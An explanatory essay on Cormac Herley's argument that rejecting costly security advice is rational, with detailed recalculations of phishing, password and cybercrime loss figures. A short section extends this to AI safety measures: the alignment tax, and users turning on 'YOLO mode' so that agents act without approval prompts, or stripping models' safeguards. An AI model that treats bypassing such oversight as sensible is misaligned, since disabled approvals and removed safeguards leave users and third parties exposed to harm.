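# Why users reject security advice, and whether costly AI safety measures will be bypassed too

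## Security advice and the people asked to follow it

Security advice is any rule, tip, warning or mandate about what people should do to stay secure. Banks, employers, websites, software makers and governments all issue it, and people ignore much of it. They pick weak passwords, reuse them across sites and click past warnings. Computer security researchers have argued since the 1990s about why people do this. The answer matters because an organisation that thinks its staff are lazy will respond differently from one that thinks its rules are bad.

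In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) argued that people who reject security advice are behaving rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. His examples were passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings, but the reasoning could also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers build in safety measures that slow users down or make the product less useful, and users can often turn these off or switch to another product. If Herley was right about security, users may bypass AI safety measures too.

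### What the advice involves

Passwords come with the most rules. In 2009, Herley listed seven common ones: a password should be long, include digits and special characters, and avoid dictionary words, and users should not write it down, share it, keep it for long or reuse it across sites.

Much of the other advice concerns phishing, a fraud in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, usually in an email, and leads the victim to a fake website that collects passwords or card numbers. The standard defence is to inspect a link before clicking on it. This was once easy to teach, since early fakes often had a string of numbers where the site's name should be. Then attackers registered addresses that differed from the real one by a single character, such as "PayPa1", with the digit 1 in place of the last letter. Later they put the real address at the start of a longer one that they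 controlled. Each trick required another instruction, and by 2009, according to Herley, a careful user had to know that the parts of a site's name decrease in importance from right to left, and that a hyphen does not separate those parts as a dot does.

Browsers also show warnings, many of them about website certificates. A certificate is a digital file used to verify a site's identity, and the browser checks it against a set of trusted authorities before opening an encrypted connection. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) explains that the check fails when an attacker is intercepting the connection, but also when the site's owner has merely set something up wrongly. The browser usually cannot tell these cases apart, so it shows a warning, which is a false alarm if there is no attack, and leaves the decision to the user.

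Users also have to install updates, which close holes that attackers could exploit. Many sites now urge them to turn on two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

Most of these tasks are small, but there are many of them and they recur. Herley counted 51 tips for ordinary users on the website of US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, and each tip led to at least a full page of text. The security burden is the time, attention and work that people lose by following security advice.

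### Why people do not comply

The traditional explanation is that people are careless. Its best-known slogan comes from Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, who liked to say that users choosing between dancing pigs and security "will pick dancing pigs every time". The remark appears in McGraw and Felten's book *Securing Java* (1999), in a passage about ActiveX, Microsoft's system for running small programs downloaded from web pages. The browser checked who had signed a program, and the user decided whether to trust the signer. A program the user accepted could do anything on the machine.

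McGraw and Felten thought most people would run whatever sounded fun, so a box demanding an instant decision was a poor defence. They preferred a "sandbox", a closed compartment that limits what an untrusted program can do. The joke was part of their argument against designing systems whose safety depends on a hurried click. People in the field went on repeating it as if it were evidence about how users decide, which it never was. Fourteen years later, Akhawe and Felt quoted it as a maxim of the profession. They traced the reputation of the "oblivious" user to a series of laboratory studies, most of which tested warnings that browser makers had since dropped or substantially changed.

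A second explanation is that the tools are at fault. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) asked users about their passwords in an online questionnaire and in interviews. About half of the 139 questionnaire replies came from employees of a technology company, and the rest came from people in organisations around the world. The 30 long interviews followed, at that company and at a construction firm.

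Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may well have been higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Half also used linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. These satisfied the rules but were easy to mix up, which again led people to write them down. In cases like these, the rules made passwords less safe.

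Other rules clashed with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for staff who worked in groups and wanted a shared one. At the construction firm, a department imposed group passwords on personal information such as email, and staff flatly rejected them. Ignorance also played a part. One employee thought a wife's maiden name would make a good password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, apparently unaware that cracking programs try lists of names and words. Both companies had staff create their own passwords but rarely told them how to do it. Their security departments preferred to reveal as little as possible because they believed that the less people knew about a defence, the harder it was to attack.

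Adams and Sasse concluded that the causes were unworkable mechanisms and how little security departments and users spoke to each other. Most of the users they studied cared about security when they could see a reason to. At the construction firm, where the threats were visible, people looked after their own passwords very well. Interviews like these are good for finding reasons that nobody had thought to ask about, but they are a weak guide to how common each reason is. People explaining their own lapses also have some motive to blame the system.

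Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to explain the dangers better. Herley builds on their work but doubts that the departments know what the dangers are. Nobody had figures on what share of people lose an account because their password was weak or because they wrote it down. Following the advice takes effort from every user, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims stand to gain from it. Some of the promised gains are also illusory, since even the strongest password does nothing against a hidden program that records keystrokes.

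On this third view, refusing security advice is the sensible choice. Herley estimates that routinely checking web addresses would take far more of users' time than phishing does. In reply to the saying that users will choose dancing pigs over security, he argues that users are never offered security, only a growing list of instructions and a vague promise of lower risk. He does not claim that the advice is worthless, and he says he is not encouraging anyone to ignore it.

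Herley agrees with Adams and Sasse that the burden is too heavy, but they differ over whether users underestimate the danger. The employee who trusted in a maiden name had clearly misunderstood how attacks work, yet may still have been right to expect no harm, because a person can reach a sensible decision on poor information. This makes the third view hard to test. Lazy users and sensible ones should both show low compliance, and both should comply more when the task gets easier. A better test is whether people take more trouble when the danger is greater.

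### Losses, costs and externalities

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and in one year phishers steal $200 from each of five of them. A direct loss is money or time taken from the victims of an attack, here $1,000 in money. The expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. For a customer who does not know whether she will be one of the five, that is 0.005 × $200, or $1 a year.

Now the bank asks every customer to inspect every link, which takes each of them an hour a year. Those 1,000 hours are an indirect cost of phishing, because the customers would have spent them on something else if phishing did not exist. Even if the inspections stopped every theft, each customer would give up an hour to save an average of one dollar.

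The time victims spend clearing up after an attack is hard to classify as a direct or indirect cost. Herley's table lists it as indirect. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues prepared at the request of the British Ministry of Defence, counts it as a direct loss and lists the cost of precautions, including the inconvenience, separately as "defence costs". The study's division is clearer because it separates the effects of an attack on its victims from the effects of precautions on everybody else.

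Herley uses "externality" more loosely than economists do. For an economist, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the textbook example of pollution. A factory owner weighs the costs of production but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills, and so produces more smoke than he would if he had to pay them. In the bank example, suppose a phisher takes over one victim's email account and uses it to cheat her cousin, who banks elsewhere, out of $300. The cousin's loss is an externality of the victim's decision to skip the inspection, but the hour she saved is not, because it was her own time.

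Herley calls all the indirect costs of crime externalities. The term fits from the criminal's side, because the criminal doesn't bear those costs. Herley cites a campaign of 350 million spam messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If one message in a hundred reached an inbox and took two seconds of the recipient's time, the recipients together lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the American minimum wage. The term also fits from the side of people who write security advice, since they use up other people's time, and Herley compares them to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. But for a user deciding whether to obey a rule, the effort is an ordinary private cost.

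Herley argues both that ignoring security advice is sensible for the individual and that everyone is better off when people ignore it. The individual has little to gain from taking care because banks refund most stolen money, and Herley finds that across the whole population the effort outweighs the losses. When there are externalities in the economists' sense, the first claim can be true and the second false. If careless customers mostly endanger other people, each of them may be right to skip the precautions even though all of them end up worse off.

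### The alignment tax

In AI, alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend. The alignment tax is the performance, money, time or convenience given up to make an AI system safer. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, uses it for the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains why the alignment tax might drive customers away, even though safety training sometimes improves a model's scores. If two companies sell similar models and safety training makes one worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards at release than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals found more users, though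 Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Developers face a similar choice, and according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to add and reduces general ability only slightly.

According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *alignment tax*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways to deal with the problem: companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Most of Herley's recommendations to the security profession are of the second kind.

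Some people have already switched off AI safety measures that they found inconvenient. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, often stop to ask for approval before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes reports of users who turned on a "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), which allows every action without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports show that some users do this, but not how many.

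The comparison with passwords also has a limit. A user who lets an agent act unprompted mainly risks their own files, but someone who strips a model's safeguards to get help with an attack puts other people at risk. Weighing that person's effort against their own losses leaves out most of the harm.

Calculations like Herley's on security advice produce an average and are only as good as their loss figures, many of which come from surveys. Game-theoretic models can be used to work out when individual neglect hurts the group, given assumptions the modeller has picked. Experiments can isolate a cause, but people may behave differently because they are in an experiment. Browser makers have records of what users did with millions of real warnings, but seldom of why. Researchers can learn the reasons from workplace interviews, but only for a few dozen people at a time. Comparisons of password policies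 provide evidence about the people who write the rules rather than the users. The record for AI is much shorter and consists mainly of test scores before and after safety training, usage records from coding agents, and altered models that developers have released for public download.

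## Herley's calculation of what advice costs and saves

Herley's argument rests on a comparison that a user could in principle make for any piece of advice. Let p be the victimisation rate, meaning the share of people whom a given attack harms in a year, and let H be the harm to each victim, in hours or dollars. A user's expected loss is then p × H a year, and advice that lowers the rate by Δp saves her Δp × H on average. It also costs her some effort, ΔCost. She comes out ahead only if

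ΔCost < Δp × H

According to Herley, security experts usually ask only whether a piece of advice reduces risk at all, which almost any advice does. They don't count the effort users spend following it.

Δp is hard to measure because it requires comparing people who follow the advice with people who don't. But Δp can't exceed p, since advice can't prevent more cases than occur. If following the advice takes more effort than p × H, it burdens people more than the attack does, however well it works. A rough figure for p is therefore often enough to rule advice out, but it can't show that the advice is worth following.

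### One second a day

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the time lost averages six minutes a year per user, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack, even if it stops every case.

For phishing, Herley takes a victimisation rate of 0.37% a year from earlier research and again assumes 10 hours per victim. On these figures, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Reading links for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

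Herley measured neither the 10 hours nor the daily minute, but the result hardly depends on the minute. If checking a link takes two seconds, a user has used up the year's 2.22 minutes after 67 links, or little more than one a week. The 10 hours matter more, but that figure would have to exceed 1,600 hours before a daily minute of checking saved more time than it took.

Herley mistakenly allows 0.36 seconds of effort a day for advice that halves the risk of phishing, when that figure applies to advice that eliminates the risk. By his own inequality, halving the risk justifies half as much effort, about 0.18 seconds a day. The mistake overstates how much effort the advice justifies, so correcting it helps his case.

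Herley values an hour of a user's time at twice the American minimum wage of $7.25, or $14.50, and counts 180 million American adults online. An hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and he suggests that security experts think of the user as a professional who bills at that hourly rate. A minute a day from each costs $15.9 billion a year, while the time that phishing victims spend clearing up is worth $96 million.

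A few scattered seconds may not be worth their share of an hourly wage, because people can do little with them. Ten hours on the phone to a bank are probably worse than ten hours spread over a year in two-second pieces, but they would have to be 164 times worse to reverse the result for phishing. The value placed on time matters more when the harm is money rather than time, because the result then depends directly on the wage used.

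### Password rules and the PayPal figure

Herley has no victimisation rate for weak or reused passwords, so he examines what each password rule could prevent.

Password strength matters less than users might think. If a website locks an account after a few wrong guesses, an attacker is unlikely to guess even a six-digit PIN. A stronger password helps when the attacker has stolen the site's password file and can guess without limit. Writing a password on a slip of paper in a wallet exposes it only to people who can get at the wallet, not to remote attackers. Changing a password regularly helps only if the change falls between the theft and the attacker's first use of it.

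The rule against reusing passwords takes the most effort to follow. Herley cites an estimate that the typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so obeying the rule would mean remembering almost four times as many. The benefit is that a password stolen from one site would no longer open an account at another, which he calls a minor reduction in risk. That judgement is outdated, because attackers now routinely try leaked passwords on other sites. Password managers have also made the rule easier to follow.

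Herley uses PayPal's fraud losses to estimate the most that all these rules could save. In Computer Weekly's interview *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, the company's security chief, Michael Barrett, gave its total fraud number as "forty-one basis points", or hundredths of a percent. Herley converts this into 0.49% of PayPal's revenue, or $8.8 million a year. Divided among 70 million active users, that is less than 13 cents each, or about one minute's pay at the minimum wage.

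The conversion contains two errors. Forty-one basis points are 0.41%, not 0.49%, and the percentage almost certainly referred to the money passing through PayPal rather than to its revenue. eBay (2007), which then owned PayPal, reported a "transaction loss rate" of 0.41% for the last quarter of 2006, defined as a share of total payment volume. The interview's figure of 133 million PayPal customers matches the number of accounts eBay reported at the end of that quarter. PayPal handled $11.0 billion during the quarter, and eBay set aside $44.7 million, or 0.41% of that amount, for transaction losses. The same share of PayPal's revenue for the quarter would have been only $1.7 million.

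The quarter was a bad one. For 2006 as a whole, eBay put the loss rate at 0.33% of $37.8 billion in payments. But even in 2008, a better year and the one from which Herley takes his user count, eBay's payment business lost nearly 20 times his $8.8 million. According to the company's *Form 10-K* for that year, it lost $171.5 million, or 0.29% of payment volume. That is $2.45 per active user. At the minimum wage, it equals 20 minutes of a user's time a year rather than one. At the $14.50 an hour that Herley uses elsewhere, it equals 10 minutes.

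This error is large, but correcting it does little to strengthen the case for the password rules. The $171.5 million includes payouts to buyers whose goods never arrived, payments from empty or closed bank accounts, and money sent by mistake, none of which a better password would have prevented. Barrett told his interviewer that phishing was not very high on the list, and Wilson (2007) reported in *PayPal CSO* that he ranked it outside the top five threats to the company's bottom line. Even if passwords were to blame for every dollar, following all the rules would be worthwhile only if it took users less than two seconds a day in total.

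### Reading links

Phishing is the only one of Herley's examples with both a victimisation rate and a total for money lost. He and a colleague had earlier estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, which is 33 cents for each of 180 million users. Herley equates this with 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage (2.7 would be closer). It is 1.4 minutes at the $14.50 an hour he usually uses.

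Herley never adds the stolen money to the value of the time victims lose, although both are part of the harm. Together they come to 87 cents per user a year, which is equivalent to 3.6 minutes of a user's time. That is still only about 1% of the time a user would spend following security advice for one minute a day.

Learning to read web addresses takes a lot of effort because the rules have so many exceptions. The Bank of Ireland ran its online banking at 365online.com, which does not contain the bank's name. PayPal loads some of its content from paypalobjects.com. Amazon owns amazon.co.uk, but Bank of the West does not control bankofthewest.co.uk. Even Herley gets one rule backwards in his table of fake addresses and the lesson each one teaches. He writes that the institution's name should appear in the path, the part after the first single slash, rather than in the host, the part before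 it.

A user who learns all this can sometimes tell that an address is bad, but she can never be sure that one is good. Checking addresses carefully, like choosing a strong password, also doesn't protect her from a program that records keystrokes.

### Who pays for fraud

Herley argues that, in practice, American banks absorb nearly all the losses that the calculation has so far assigned to users. Wells Fargo promised to cover all funds that an unauthorised person removed through its online services, and the investment firm Fidelity made a similar promise. Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, underlies these guarantees. It limits the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. Carelessness doesn't raise the limit, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. PayPal went further than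 it believed the rule required and, according to eBay, refunded consumers' unauthorised losses in full.

Herley concludes from this that a customer whose bank refunds everything gains nothing by avoiding phishing. That can't be right on his own figures, because the customer still spends the 10 hours clearing up, so refunds remove only the money from H.

Refunds also change who bears the loss without changing its size. A bank that refunds its customers has to recover the money somewhere, most likely from the same customers through fees or lower interest. Refunds therefore help to explain why an individual doesn't bother with precautions, but they aren't evidence that the precautions are wasteful for everyone taken together. Herley's case for that claim depends on the $60 million total, whoever pays it.

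Banks also have a financial reason to be careful with advice. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed an agent's help to reset a password, at $10 each, it would cost the bank $48 million. Herley estimates that all phishers in America took only $60 million from customers across all banks.

### Worst cases and averages

Herley thinks experts keep giving the advice because they reason from the worst case. A phishing victim may lose her savings and spend weeks getting them back, and a warning that describes this is accurate. But if 0.37% of users fall victim in a year, the harm to a victim is 270 times the harm to the average user, and a user deciding whether to check a link faces the average harm. The gap is wider for rarer attacks. Herley puts the rate close to zero for the attacks that certificate warnings are meant to prevent, and as far as he could tell, all of those warnings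 were false alarms.

Herley's proposals follow from the inequality. Researchers should measure what users lose, in time as well as money, because nobody can say how much effort a threat deserves without knowing the victimisation rate. The effort should be in proportion to that rate, and for very rare attacks there may be no general advice worth giving. Advice also wastes less time when it reaches only the people at risk. One project he praises replaced phishing pages with a page of instruction, so only people who had clicked the link spent time on the lesson.

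Herley also wants experts to withdraw advice that is no longer useful. He compares this to declassifying documents, because the official who does it takes on the trouble and gets nothing in return. He wants experts to rank the remaining advice, since nobody can follow 51 tips and users have no sensible way to choose from an unordered list.

### Where the calculation is weak

Some people's risk is far from average. Suppose the owner of a small firm has a 2% chance each year of losing $50,000 that no bank will refund. Her expected loss is $1,000 a year, so at $14.50 an hour she could sensibly spend 11 minutes a day preventing it. This is consistent with Herley's inequality if she uses her own numbers. The mistake is to use the national average to decide whether advice is worth giving to anyone. In a discussion of *Rational Ignorance* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, one reader noted that corporate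 bank accounts lacked the protection consumers had and that attacks on them had led to lawsuits.

Expected loss is also a poor guide to harms that could ruin someone. People pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire, and few would call them irrational. The blogger thought Herley should have taken this reasoning further. He suggested that if phishing costs so little per person, an insurer could cover each person for a dollar a year, and antivirus companies could include the cover in their subscriptions. Insurance would take almost no effort from users, though it wouldn't give victims their time back.

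Herley's H consists of hours and dollars, which leaves out distress and the loss of privacy. These are the main harm for some victims, such as when a stranger reads years of their email. A minute a day for a year is worth $88 at Herley's rate. With a victimisation rate of 0.37%, spending that minute reading links would break even if the average victim put the total harm at about $24,000. That seems too high for a typical stolen card number, but quite plausible for someone whose stalker gets into her account.

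A harder problem is that the observed losses already reflect whatever precautions people take. If users stopped taking them, p would rise, and we can't infer from today's losses by how much. So p × H limits only what *additional* care could save, not the value of the care users already take. Herley has a fair answer for passwords, since most users ignore the rules and their obedience therefore can't be what keeps losses low. The answer is weaker for links, because many people do avoid obviously strange emails, and phishing might be far more profitable if they didn't.

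Precautions by companies matter too. Barrett credited PayPal's low fraud rate to software that looks for unusual behaviour on accounts. eBay's *Form 10-Q* (2008) gives the same explanation for a fall in the loss rate from 0.33% of payment volume in the first quarter of 2007 to 0.24% a year later. This is consistent with Herley's argument, because software on a company's servers takes none of the user's time. But a low victimisation rate may be the result of such precautions, so it doesn't prove that the threat was minor to begin with.

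The gap in Herley's calculation that has grown most since 2009 concerns refunds. Regulation E and the Wells Fargo guarantee apply only to transfers the customer did not authorise. If a caller persuades her to send the money herself, she has authorised the transfer, and her bank may well refuse to refund it. Herley's examples involve criminals who steal a password and use it, but much of the money Americans now lose online goes to criminals who persuade the victim to pay.

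### The sum with 2025 losses

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The figure comes from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and fraud accounted for 85% of it. Phishing and spoofing produced the most complaints (191,561), but other crimes accounted for most of the losses. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) gives $8.65 billion for investment fraud, $3.05 billion for business email compromise (in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment), and $2.13 billion for fake technical support.

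The table converts these totals and the earlier ones into the daily effort per user at which advice would break even, if it prevented the entire loss and users' time were worth $14.50 an hour. It divides PayPal's losses by 70 million users and the others by Herley's 180 million.

| Losses counted | Loss per person per year | Break-even effort per day |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing in Herley's paper, money only | $0.33 | 0.2 seconds |
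| Phishing in Herley's paper, money and victims' time | $0.87 | 0.6 seconds |
| PayPal's payment losses, 2008 | $2.45 | 1.7 seconds |
| FBI total for 2025, without the three scams above | $39 | 27 seconds |
| FBI total for 2025 | $116 | 79 seconds |

Using the full FBI total, a minute a day on security would be worth the time if it prevented all internet crime. That assumption is very generous, and the break-even figure of 79 seconds is also on the high side. More Americans are online now than in 2009, so the loss per person is lower than $116. Prices have also risen by roughly half, and adjusting the value of an hour to match would lower the figure to about 53 seconds. That time has to cover every precaution against every online crime. Even the full 79 seconds, divided among the 51 tips Herley counted, would leave only a second and a half for each.

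The FBI figure is also too low in that many victims never report their losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the losses about seven times higher once unreported fraud is included, which would raise the allowance to more than nine minutes a day. Because the estimates differ so much, the reliability of the loss figures matters as much as the logic of the inequality.

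The size of each loss has changed most. Herley's $60 million, shared among 0.37% of 180 million users, comes to $90 per phishing victim. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with an average loss of about $20,700. This average overstates the typical loss, because people who lose $90 seldom report it to the FBI. The losses also fall unevenly. Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion, more than a third of the total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. More than half of all the losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Victims of cryptocurrency fraud usually have no bank to ask for a refund.

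None of this justifies the advice that Herley criticized. A strong password doesn't protect someone who willingly sends her savings to a fake investment adviser, and reading links helps only when the scam depends on a false address. But business email compromise sometimes begins with a stolen password, so leaving it out of the 27-second row slightly favors Herley's argument.

The inequality does favour rules that take almost no effort until the rare day they apply, unlike checking links, which takes effort every day. Investment fraud cost $48 per person in 2025, on the same count of 180 million. Suppose everyone spent one minute a year learning never to invest through someone who first contacted them online. That minute is worth 24 cents, so the lesson would pay for itself if it prevented about one dollar in every 200 of these losses. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people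 remember the rule when it applies.

### Herley's replies and his later position

In the blog discussion, Herley agreed that pooling the risk was a promising alternative and called the paper an initial attempt to show that users face a bad trade-off. Another reader complained that the paper pandered to laziness and said his own pre-teen coped with passwords better than the adults Herley was defending. He also argued that cost-benefit analyses of security usually leave out too much, including the damage that hijacked computers do to other people. Herley did not reply to him on the blog.

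Herley later answered the general complaint that security can't be reduced to calculation. *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, a profile by his employer, Microsoft Research, quotes him on the proverb that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure. He says that a pound of prevention is not better than an ounce of cure, and that people who can't tell how much of each they need are "simply hand-waving". This is a fair reply to anyone who recommends a precaution without numbers, but it also applies to some of his own inputs, such as the 10 hours.

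Herley restates his argument most fully in *More is Not the Answer* (2014), which shifts the burden of proof. In 2009 he had set out to show that particular advice costs more than it saves. Here he argues that whoever asks for users' time must show that the benefit is greater than the cost, so missing data count against the advice. To show the scale, he calculates that if two billion people each spend five seconds a day entering passwords, they use 1,389 working years every day.

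He also changes his argument about whether users are right. He concedes that they might be wrong about the costs and benefits, but says that where nobody can force them to comply, their judgement is "the final court of appeal". As a practical matter this is hard to dispute, because advice that people won't follow protects nobody. Herley tells experts to stop giving orders they know users will disobey. But saying that users have the final say is a different claim from the one in the 2009 title, since they can still be wrong to ignore good advice. Herley still believes that most of the evidence is on the users' side, and he still needs the loss figures to support that belief.

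The later paper handles the problem of averages better. Herley writes that people in rich countries have about a hundred accounts with passwords, and that the same investment site may hold millions of dollars for one customer and a few hundred for another. Most advice suits the valuable accounts, but experts apply it to all the others too. He admits that an attacker can sometimes use an unimportant account to reach an important one, but doubts that this is typical, because not everyone is hacked every day. He also concedes that the field has no good way to tell which precautions people can safely skip on a minor account.

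Herley would also ask users for effort only as a last resort. For example, a website can protect people against the theft of its password file by asking every user for a password strong enough to survive unlimited guessing, or by storing the file more securely. Strong passwords take effort from each new user, while securing the file is largely a single job for the site's engineers. He also thinks experts should say nothing when they can't explain what they mean, as with the instruction to avoid "suspicious links".

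Finally, Herley proposes that advice be "effort-neutral". Anyone who wants more of users' time for one precaution should name another that users can drop. This rule would work for an employer, who controls most of what its staff have to do. It is harder to see who would apply it to the public. If a bank drops one of its password rules, it cannot stop another website from adding a rule that takes up the time saved.

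## How cybercrime losses are estimated, and why the figures mislead

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined the best-known surveys of cybercrime losses and concluded that they should not be trusted at all.

A loss survey asks a sample of people how much they lost, adds up the answers and scales the sum to the whole population:

estimated total = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of reported losses

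When a survey of 1,000 people is scaled up to a population of 200 million, each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the estimate. If one respondent invents a loss of $50,000, the national total rises by $10 billion. Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* gives an example with 5,000 respondents, where one false claim of $25,000 still adds $1 billion.

Underreporting rarely offsets this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the estimate by $100 million, so it would take 100 such victims to cancel the one invented claim. But if the crime affects 2% of people, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 victims.

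The paper's title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages have to match. The gap nearly disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men with very large claims probably account for most of it. Researchers can detect this exaggeration by comparing men's answers with women's, but they have no similar check for surveys of cybercrime losses.

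### Few victims, large losses

Honest answers can mislead too, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley compare this to wealth, which roughly follows a Pareto distribution. In their version, the top fraction P of the population holds a share W of the total:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more unequal the distribution. For American wealth, α is about 2.32, which means the richest 1% hold a third of the total. A survey of 1,000 households therefore estimates a third of the country's wealth from about ten answers.

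Cybercrime losses appear to be even more concentrated. Among complaints of monetary loss that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center referred to the police, the mean loss was $5,580, while the median (the loss of the victim in the middle) was $575. A mean so far above the median is a sign that losses are concentrated among a few victims. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with this mean and median, 1% of victims suffer 78% of the losses.

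Records of actual incidents also show a wide gap between mean and median, so exaggeration may not be the only cause. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the American government's cybersecurity agency, cites a database of 1,900 incidents at organisations, in which the mean cost was $19.1 million and the median was $196,000. Huge losses do occur, so a survey that discards every large answer will also be wrong.

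Small samples usually make loss estimates too low, which works against Florêncio and Herley's argument, and they say little about it. By their own figures for wealth, a survey of 1,000 households has a one in ten chance of reaching anyone in the richest 0.01%, who hold 11% of the total. Surveys that miss these people tend to underestimate wealth. False answers push loss estimates up, however, and a small sample occasionally produces one that is far too high.

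Surveys can also overstate rare crimes in two ways. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer, the estimated victimisation rate will be about five times the true one. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported cases may be invented.

### What the surveys found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 4,057 adults in 2003 and put losses from identity theft at $47 billion. In 2006 it surveyed 4,917 adults and estimated $15.6 billion, after excluding two answers. One respondent had claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property, which is not identity theft, and another had claimed $485,000, which did not fit the rest of the interview. Including both would have added $37.3 billion, for a total of about $53 billion. The FTC acknowledged that closer checking may explain the entire apparent fall.

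Herley's assumption that a phishing victim spends 10 hours clearing up was reasonable, if slightly low. In the 2006 survey, the median victim of identity theft spent four hours, but a tenth of victims spent at least 55 and a twentieth at least 130, which implies a mean of at least 11 hours. The assumption is far too low for the worst cases. In a survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 203 people who had sought help from an identity-theft charity reported spending an average of 68 hours.

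Surveys of phishing are weaker because they rely on so few victims. Javelin, a research firm, telephoned 4,000 people in 2005, and 4.25% said they had suffered identity theft. Of those, 1.7%, or three people, blamed phishing. Javelin extrapolated from these three to estimate national losses of $367 million.

The most widely quoted figure came from another research firm, Gartner. According to Virus Bulletin's *$3.2 billion lost in phishing attacks in 2007* (2007), Gartner surveyed more than 4,500 adults and estimated that 3.6 million Americans had lost an average of $886 each, or $3.2 billion in total. At that rate the sample contained about 100 victims. Their median loss was $200, so a few of them must have accounted for much of the total.

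### Two ways to count phishing victims

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) estimated losses of $61 million, about a fiftieth of Gartner's total. The $60 million in Herley's later calculation comes from this estimate.

They avoided asking people whether they had been phished. One of their sources was a browser toolbar that recorded when users typed an existing password into a known phishing site. Over three weeks, 101 of 436,000 users did so, a rate of 0.4% a year. The other was a study by Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, who found visitor statistics that phishers had left exposed on their own sites. They estimated 30 victims for each of 9,347 sites and doubled the result to allow for a large gang whose sites they had left out. The total is 0.34% of the 165 million American internet users.

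Herley and Florêncio took 0.37% as the rate, assumed that half of these people had their accounts compromised, and multiplied by Gartner's median loss:

0.0037 × 0.5 × 165 million × $200 = $61 million

| Estimate | Evidence | Share of people phished a year | Loss per victim | American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin, 2005 | 4,000 surveyed | 0.07% | $2,820 | $367 million |
| Gartner, 2005 | 5,000 surveyed | 0.5% | $774 | $929 million |
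| Gartner, 2007 | 4,500 surveyed | 2.18% | $886 | $3.2 billion |
| Herley and Florêncio, 2008 | Toolbar records and phishing sites | 0.37%, half with compromised accounts | $200 | $61 million |

The victimisation rate is the stronger half of their estimate, because it is based on what people did. But the close match between the two measurements may be partly luck. Anderson and colleagues treat Moore and Clayton's victim count as worldwide. If it is, dividing it by the number of American users alone makes the rate too high.

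The loss per victim is the less reliable half of the estimate. The total is the number of victims multiplied by the mean loss, and the median is much lower than the mean when a few people lose a great deal. Herley and Florêncio used the median because they didn't trust Gartner's mean, which would have made their total $270 million. They warn that their estimate could be off by a factor of two or more, but using the median could by itself make it too low by a factor of four.

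Herley's conclusion about reading links holds with either set of figures. Even with Gartner's victim count and its $3.2 billion loss estimate, his calculation would justify only about 14 seconds of checking links a day.

### Defence spending and criminal income

Anderson and colleagues set out to cover every kind of cybercrime. They were responding to a report by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, that put the annual cost to Britain at £27 billion. Detica said companies bore £21 billion of this, mainly through espionage and stolen business secrets, but few experts believed the estimate.

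The study uses the best evidence for each crime, such as bank fraud statistics, criminals' leaked accounts and test purchases from spammers. Where only a British or only a worldwide figure exists, it usually assumes that Britain accounts for 5% of the world total. It counts what criminals earn separately from what their victims lose.

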